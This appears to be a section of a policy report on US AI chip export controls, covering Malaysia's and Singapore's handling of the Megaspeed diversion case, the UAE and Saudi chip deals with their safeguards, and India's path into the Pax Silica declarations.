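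The detailed wording is weaker than the announcement, because in practice an exporter's first duty is to give notice. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Under this clause, people must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will be misused, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* tells exporters to email a form 30 days before shipping, and officials then decide whether they need a permit.

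The directive's legal purpose is also an odd fit. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), it restricts chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction, but a trader sending servers to a Chinese shopping site could argue that he had no reason to suspect such a use. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the directive to concern that companies were using Malaysia to get around US export controls, which is surely closer to the real motive.

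The directive applies only to US-origin chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so it does not cover Huawei's. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who uses them, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). TechNode Global reported that MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the control list. The directive took effect the day MITI announced it, and MITI could probably withdraw it as quickly if the US government lost interest.

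Malaysia's directive may have delayed the country's addition to the American list by sixteen months, but it did not prevent it. The Russia rule exempted South Korea for adopting matching controls. The November 2026 rule offers no such exemption, so Malaysia has less reason to strengthen its directive.

### What Malaysia could lose

Data centres accounted for RM1.25 billion of approved investment in Malaysia in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In the first nine months of 2026 the figure, including cloud computing, was RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2 per cent, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The government has approved 117 data centres, 55 of which are operating.

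Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or about 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs ordinary websites, but 758 H100 chips at one data centre would exceed the American threshold, and they draw only about 1.1 to 1.5 megawatts, including cooling and networking. Almost any sizeable AI data centre with mainly Chinese customers will therefore need a licence.

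Lenders reacted before the rule came out. After news reports on 8 November about Megaspeed and Nvidia, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data centre business had reportedly housed Megaspeed's chips, lost an eighth of its market value that week. Investment approvals had already slowed. They totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and less than RM28 billion in the third quarter, although a few very large projects can distort a single quarter's figure.

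Local complaints have been mostly about money and uncertainty. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had not fled Johor, the state with the most data centres, but that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of one Malaysian project, now in Shanghai, thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. If he is right, some operators will have power contracts but no customers. They might consider using Huawei's chips for the Chinese clients they can no longer serve with Nvidia's, if Huawei has enough to supply them and they are willing to ignore the American warning.

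### Two weeks in November

Malaysia had little law to apply when the scandal broke. Renting computing power to Chinese companies was still legal, and the permit rule covered only chips leaving the country. On 10 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because nobody had produced credible evidence or made a formal request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

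The government's position then hardened quickly. On 13 November MITI denied that it had cleared Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left. On 18 November Johari said data centres should comply with the new American rule, which would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing terms and then inform all 117 projects. By then Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, though Johari still wanted the accusers to produce shipping documents.

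On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The next day MITI said Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data centre not to host them, rent them space or provide them with services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). That goes further than the American listing, which restricts sending controlled items to the companies, but it is only advice. MITI also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, one of three companies the United States had listed under Malaysia, is Indonesian.

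### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", its Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But the ministry expects companies to take such controls into account, and it objects to anyone using a Singapore company to evade them by fraud.

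Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in buying servers. The maximum sentence is 20 years. American law makes suppliers care where a server will end up, so a buyer who lies about this may commit fraud under Singapore's law. A buyer who told the truth and then shipped the server to China could break American law without committing that fraud. Singapore's fraud law protects suppliers from being deceived and the country's reputation as a place to do business. It would remain in force if Washington dropped its chip controls, but buyers would then have little reason to lie and this kind of case would mostly disappear.

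The Megaspeed case shows how hard such violations are to prove. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. They needed records from Supermicro, an American server maker, which cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked the US government for help in July 2025 and several times from that September, but says it received little. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to tie Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, to any false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six people other than Huang continues,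 but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published their own account on 16 November. Commerce started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company and interviewed Huang "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". Singapore says it first learned of American interest in the company then. If so, the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for about four months. The American account does not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests for help.

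### Partner one day, diversion risk the next

On 15 November Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica statement on protecting sensitive AI technology, with the United States and eight other countries. The next day the Department of Commerce named Singapore as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

This is probably partly because American officials were pursuing different aims. The State Department was courting partners, while the Treasury and the National Security Council were responsible for the rule. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore several times until his own department came under fire.

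The two decisions can be reconciled, because a government can be a willing partner while companies registered in its territory move chips to China, as allegedly happened in Singapore with Megaspeed. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Qatar and the Emirates among the signatories, but they also need licences for advanced chips, so signing did not bring easier access. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand did not sign, and the rule treats them the same as Singapore. A government deciding whether to join the next American initiative might reasonably ask what Singapore gained by signing.

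Singapore responded by bargaining. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, used the same phrase in San Francisco. Nobody has published terms for trusted access. American-owned buyers in Singapore are already exempt from the licence requirement, so locally owned companies presumably want a similar exemption.

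On 24 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Twelve days earlier his government had said it did not enforce other countries' controls. The mechanism is consistent with that policy if it only shares information, which Singapore had been requesting since 2025. Singapore will have abandoned the policy if it starts stopping shipments that break no Singapore law.

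### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was "prepared" for the rule and would look more closely at data centres because it did not want Thailand to become a route for American goods to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them. Ang reports that Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, and found server racks with no AI chips in them. The empty racks suggested that the chips had never been installed there, but did not show where they were.

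### Enforcement or paperwork?

Singapore offers the best evidence that governments in the region can enforce their own rules. Its police say they opened the server investigation without a foreign request, and prosecutors have taken people to court. The police also declined to charge Alice Huang, despite American interest in her, because they thought the evidence was too thin, which suggests they may not have been acting merely to please Washington.

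Malaysia's record looks more like paper compliance. Sixteen months after the permit rule began, MITI still had to ask customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. Permit records could not have answered this, because smugglers do not apply for permits. The rule also did not stop the flow of AI servers through Malaysia to China that SemiAnalysis inferred from 2026 prices. The Malaysian government has mostly acted within days of American pressure, including over Huawei, the permit rule and the Entity List. The estrangement hypothesis predicts this pattern of compliance. It also predicts spending on alternative suppliers, but there is little sign of that so far.

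None of these measures deals with AI safety, which Singapore works on independently of the chip rules. In October it agreed to technical exchanges between Anthropic and Singapore's own AI safety institutions, and it has discussed incident reporting with Norway and Finland, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

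Malaysia might yet adopt a more useful measure. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. The government wants applicants to disclose who will operate a site, where it is and how many AI chips they will bring in. Johari said the aim was to keep restricted chips in Malaysia. The government also has its own reasons to want this information, because the 117 approved data centres could eventually need 23,500 megawatts, about seventeen times today's capacity. A register of large computing sites could also help a future safety agreement, although the proposal as Johari described it would not record who uses the chips.

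## The Gulf states: chips in exchange for safeguards

The Gulf monarchies have needed licences to buy American AI chips since November 2023, while Malaysia and Singapore could buy them freely until late 2026. The Gulf states therefore began bargaining earlier, and they had cheap energy and a great deal of capital to offer. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this bargaining. Its main AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment, took on an American shareholder and accepted American conditions on who may use its computers. In return, it can buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, at least until April 2027.

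### G42 picks a side

G42 builds data centres and AI models in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In 2023 G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, but it also wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips.

In December 2023, weeks after the licence requirement took effect, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips, Al-Monitor (2023) reported. "We cannot work with both sides," he said in an interview quoted by Confino (2023). He also faced pressure over G42's links with Huawei and other Chinese companies, which The New York Times had just described. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China urged the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, and in February he welcomed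 news that it had sold its Chinese stakes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

The sale changed less than it seemed to, because Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and the firm that took over its investment fund. The $10 billion fund, 42XFund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Middle East Institute. But that July, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. According to Bloomberg, the move raised questions about whether G42 was keeping to the spirit of its secret 2023 deal with the Biden administration.

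In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in the UAE-based AI company G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its systems as part of the deal (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later called the investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

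The investment came with what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted both governments while drafting it. It commits the companies to meet or exceed American standards on physical and computer security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI" and customer checks.

Microsoft's own licences show how many chips this sort of assurance could secure. Microsoft says it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time for the much newer GB300. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, against 60,000 for the B300 processor in a GB300. If Microsoft converted by that measure, the 60,400 figure represents about 5,000 new processors.

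The assurance agreement outlived the administration that encouraged it, which the later Gulf deals have not yet had the chance to do. It may have survived easily because both administrations wanted G42 to drop Huawei and work with Microsoft. It is also a private contract, so it does not need a new president to renew it.

### Five gigawatts and four paragraphs

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. G42 would build it, starting with one gigawatt, and American companies would run the data centres. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then (The National, 2025).

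That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. At Heim's figure of two kilowatts per chip, each year's imports would need another gigawatt of power.

None of these chip numbers is in the text the governments published. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long. It promises American help with the first gigawatt, "robust US security standards", an easier path for Emirati investment in the United States, and a working group within 30 days. It has no quota, no list of safeguards and no penalty for breaking them. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the official statements did not specify which chips the campus would get.

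Other statements added a few details. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments".

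Saudi Arabia's AI announcements that week were mostly commercial. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just created an AI company, Humain, which ordered 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia and talked of acquiring several hundred thousand chips over five years. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership only in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

### From 35,000 chips to a list of approved buyers

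During that visit, on 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), so its authorisation covered about 6 per cent of the planned purchase.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list them but said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the department had not settled all the details when it announced the approvals.

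If each GB300 is counted as one B300, 35,000 of them come to 2.1 billion TPP. Biden's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licences for the whole of the UAE at 790 million TPP through 2027. But it would have let a single company that met published security standards have the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s, or roughly 84,000 B300s, by the end of 2027. So G42 did not obviously get more than a well-secured company could have had under the rule, though it got its chips on terms that nobody else could read or apply for. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, observes that the Trump administration has in practice imposed many of the rule's controls and customer checks, but country by country or deal by deal.

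The UAE's position improved again on 10 July 2026, when a BIS rule moved it from group D:4, whose members need licences for AI chips, to A:5, the group for close partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). India had reached A:5 after joining three of the four main export control groups. The UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of them, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

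A:5 status would normally end the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted a list of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other company in the UAE must still get a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce should decide such requests within 30 days. BIS also intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

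If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by the date set for them, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). It is unclear whether selling a minority stake would be enough.

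### The war and the building work

The war on Iran was a major reason for the July rule. BIS credited the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the campaign, which Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the rule as a reward for that help. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls, four years after traders in Dubai had become a main route for electronics to Russia. The controls may have improved that much, but BIS's account of why the UAE deserved better treatment begins with military help and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

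The war did not shrink the announced plans. In late October the Abu Dhabi campus was still supposed to reach five gigawatts, and G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At two kilowatts a chip, that first stage could power about 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025. American companies with their own permission could use some of that capacity.

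In Saudi Arabia, servers with AMD's MI355X chips were running for Humain's customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In October Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more processors and up to 84 megawatts, starting before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts. Elon Musk's xAI had earlier announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. These projects are large, but the computing capacity either country has switched on is still far below what its leaders announced in 2025.

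### What the safeguards require

Most of the detail comes from G42. Its chips are to run in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. In 2026 it also announced a plan to monitor the chips more closely. The table sorts these measures by whether they would be useful to an agreement on AI safety.

| Safeguard | What G42 or the UAE has said | Use for a safety agreement |
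|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Both governments will tighten checks on who uses the campus | Would identify who has enough computing power to train a leading model |
| Physical and network security | Access controls, staff screening, constant logging and separated systems, on principles from US government standards | Makes it harder to steal a model |
| Location checks | G42 "intends" to verify where each regulated chip is | Would let inspectors count chips in large clusters |
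| Tracking of computing | G42 "intends" to track use with cryptographic methods | Could reveal very large training runs, if the records go into that much detail |
| Audits | Regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments | Useful if a safety body could see the results |
| Removal of Chinese hardware and investments | G42 says it has cut these ties | Almost none |
| American ownership | G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or reapply | None |

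G42 has only promised the two most interesting safeguards. It stated an "intent to develop and implement" a monitoring system that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the system could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. If it works, it would provide information that BIS could not get about Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, where officers had to visit buildings and look for servers.

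But "authorised" here means authorised under American export rules. The system is supposed to catch unauthorised customers, and would not catch an approved one training a dangerous model. The published terms do not require an American laboratory using the campus to test its models, report accidents or limit the size of a training run. The "responsible AI" part of the agreement between Microsoft and G42 might go further, but Microsoft does not explain what it requires.

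A safety agreement could still reuse much of this equipment. A log that shows which customer used 50,000 chips for three months can be used to look for either a Chinese company or an undeclared training run. Changing who reads the log would be harder. At present the information goes to the two governments, and a third country worried about what was being trained in Abu Dhabi would have no right to ask for it.

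*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear the campus's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. When BIS put G42 on the approved list, it warned that approval does not override its controls on particular uses and users. The November 2026 rule on remote access is one of those controls, so although G42 can buy tens of thousands of chips without asking, it should now need permission to rent Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 200 B300s.

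### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and their Chinese suppliers

Saudi Arabia has negotiated for chips while keeping more of its ties to China. Huawei opened a cloud data centre region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba has a cloud joint venture in the kingdom. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the state oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that the United States put on the Entity List in January 2025. Aramco also runs the Chinese model DeepSeek in its own data centre, and its chief executive has praised the model.

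These ties now come close to Humain, because Aramco has bought 49 per cent of it for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). This does not necessarily put any chips at risk, since a minority owner can invest in a Chinese company without that company using Humain's servers. But G42 had to give up investments of this sort, and the Commerce Department has not published what it asked of Humain.

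Saudi Arabia is still in D:4. It has company-by-company authorisations, which the Commerce Department can expand or stop, but no standing list like the UAE's. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington offers comparable treatment to other Gulf states.

Qatar is further behind. Neither the November 2025 authorisations nor the July 2026 rule covered a Qatari company, though the American companies on the Emirati list could presumably apply for licences to build in Qatar. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Qatar's largest tie with China is gas, which it sells to two Chinese state companies under 27-year contracts, though Huawei has supplied its phone networks. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, so military usefulness alone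 does not seem enough to secure access to chips. It had no company with a long record of American inspection, as G42 had, and it made its AI plans later.

The UAE has not cut China off either. Its two phone companies built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone may download Qwen's weights, and American chip rules do not restrict this. But the UAE keeps Chinese equipment away from the buildings where the American chips are, a form of hedging that Washington has so far tolerated.

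### Controls won, or access sold

Supporters of the Gulf deals can point to a change in behaviour. In 2023 the region's leading AI company was buying from Huawei, and within six months it had promised to stop. The licence requirement gave it a strong reason to, and no Chinese supplier could offer comparable chips in the quantities it wanted. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) adds a strategic argument for the deals. It describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" in which the United States must add computing capacity abroad as well as at home, and it identifies the Gulf as the main overseas location. It still suggests publicising the security requirements.

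The request for publication is reasonable. So far, only the two governments and the companies can verify the controls, though supporters often call them verifiable.

Critics reply that Washington traded access for money. The short text of the May 2025 framework covered both chips and Emirati investment in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). None of this proves that the investments led to the rule, since the war and the commercial interests of American cloud companies could also explain it. But it makes the rule harder to defend as a judgement about security, and another government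 trying to learn what earns access might conclude that safeguards matter less than money.

The supporters' best evidence also comes from before 2025, when G42 could not be sure of getting any chips. US officials used to argue over licences for companies like G42, partly because those companies might have Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule would end that debate. Ending it gives up some of the leverage that produced the safeguards. The April 2027 deadline restores some of that leverage, but Washington has tied the deadline to G42's nationality instead of its security record.

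Another weak point is that the terms may not last. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf's relationship with Nvidia is "pretty solid and institutional" and rests on agreements between governments, so he did not expect the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 to threaten it. But BIS wrote the July rule without asking for public comments and could rewrite it the same way. Lawmakers are also trying to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which would turn G42's voluntary plan into a legal duty for suppliers.

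A future administration could refuse to license the next generation of chips, but chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there, many of them serving Amazon's or Microsoft's customers. Early's research on sanctions found that allies could expect Washington to forgive them when their traders broke the rules. A campus full of American companies' servers would give the UAE another reason to expect forgiveness.

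The UAE has made a stronger bargain of this kind before, which its ambassador mentioned when he defended the AI deal. In 2009 it signed a binding nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in which it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It wrote the ban into law and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its plants. The agreement went before Congress, runs for thirty years and has stayed in force through three changes of president. The chip deal relies instead on an American regulation and company audits, and G42's place in it expires after nine months.

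## India: from second tier to Pax Silica

India can buy Nvidia's best chips more freely than Brazil, Malaysia or any Gulf state, and it did not have to accept conditions like those the United States set for G42. The AI Diffusion Rule put that position in doubt for four months in 2025. Since then India has signed at least three American-led statements on AI and its supply chains, none of them legally binding.

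### What the second tier would have cost

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that pays private data centres to rent AI chips cheaply to Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The cabinet approved it in March 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years and a first target of 10,000 chips. On 30 January 2025, a little over two weeks after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that ten companies had offered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s.

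Those Nvidia chips, at 15,832 TPP each, come to about 228 million TPP, or 29 per cent of the rule's cap of 790 million on what India could have imported under ordinary licences through 2027. Some would not have counted, because the cap excluded small orders. The mission later grew to about 38,000 chips of various kinds. Even if all had been H100s, they would have used about three quarters of the cap.

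Private plans were much larger. That month Bloomberg reported that Reliance, India's biggest company, was planning a data centre in Gujarat that could reach three gigawatts. At two kilowatts a chip, one gigawatt could run 500,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which together would have 25 times the computing power that the cap allowed the whole country. The separate allowance for companies that met BIS's security standards was equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, but B200s with the same total computing power would have used only about 250 megawatts.

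Ashok Chandak, who heads the trade body India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, also expected little effect in 2025 but warned that companies might have to delay or shrink data centres with several hundred thousand chips. The government said little in public and raised the matter in trade talks. In May 2025 Reuters reported that India was asking for easier American export rules on AI, chips and other technologies, comparable to those for Britain, Australia and Japan. Officials seem to have minded India's second-tier rank as much as the cap itself, since the public programme could have operated within the cap.

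BIS dropped the rule that month, and by the end of May the IndiaAI Mission had about 34,000 chips on offer. The withdrawal probably had little to do with the increase, because companies need months to prepare such bids. But the withdrawal did remove the limit on gigawatt projects by Indian companies. Its effect on American companies' projects is harder to judge. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI data centre project in the port city of Visakhapatnam, and in December Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India, but the Diffusion Rule would also have let both companies build there, within its 7 per cent limit for any one country.

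### A coalition that started without India

On 12 December 2025 the State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but India did not attend.

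The Indian government's first critics over Pax Silica complained that it had failed to get India into the group. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, said India would have benefited from being in it and linked the omission to the worsening relations between President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

On 12 January 2026 Qatar became the eighth country to sign, according to MeriTalk, and the Emirates followed later that month. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that India would be invited. India signed on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which produced a separate declaration. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, signed alongside Gor and Jacob Helberg of the State Department, according to an Indian foreign ministry statement reported by Gulf Today (2026).

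The two sides described the event differently. Krishnan called it "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values", while Helberg said the signatories were rejecting "weaponized dependency" and "blackmail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*. Gor spoke of whether "free societies will control the commanding heights of the global economy", as quoted in Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. But Helberg also told CNBC that Pax Silica was "really not about China", according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026). India could sign more comfortably if that was the official position, even if people doubted it.

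### Twenty-five members, thirty-five signatories

At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, 35 governments signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, but only some of them belong to Pax Silica. Some accounts mistake the signatories for members and give Pax Silica 35 members. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that after the summit the State Department published a list of the signatories and, separately, the names of ten countries that had joined Pax Silica that week. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a reposted Reuters story, also distinguishes signatories from members.

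Membership means having signed the December declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. Other summer totals differ slightly, partly because some count the EU and Taiwan separately.

A smaller group went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. The ten signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission are expected to follow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026).

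### What the texts commit their signatories to

The table covers these documents and the bilateral statement that India and the United States added in February.

| Text | Signatories | Main undertakings | Closest it comes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on investment security and technology protection | Calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security |
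| India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | 2 | Align regulation, strengthen chip and energy supply chains | Rejects a "paralysis of fear" about AI |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Support "pro-innovation regulation", explore exporting AI systems together | Mentions "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, set up working groups | Proposes a group on security and resilience |

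None of them is a treaty. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* (the Government of Lithuania's copy of the December text), the signatories "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend". They come closest to promising chips when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, so a government that was refused chips would have no clause to cite.

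In one sentence that bears directly on export controls, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies. American policies include the chip rules, so American officials could quote the sentence when asking India to help stop diversion. India could reply that "respective" means each country enforces its own policies, and that India's do not include the American rules.

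The San Francisco text is more specific. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists two classes of assets that members should protect. One is sensitive technology, including software, materials, know-how and production methods whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military or intelligence advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

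Like CoCom, Pax Silica is not a treaty, but it lacks the common lists and the veto over one another's exports that CoCom members had. Helberg has called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", as reported in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The working groups could turn the shared definition of sensitive technology into a common list, which governments could then write into their laws. That would fit the convergence hypothesis, but at the end of November the groups had still only been proposed.

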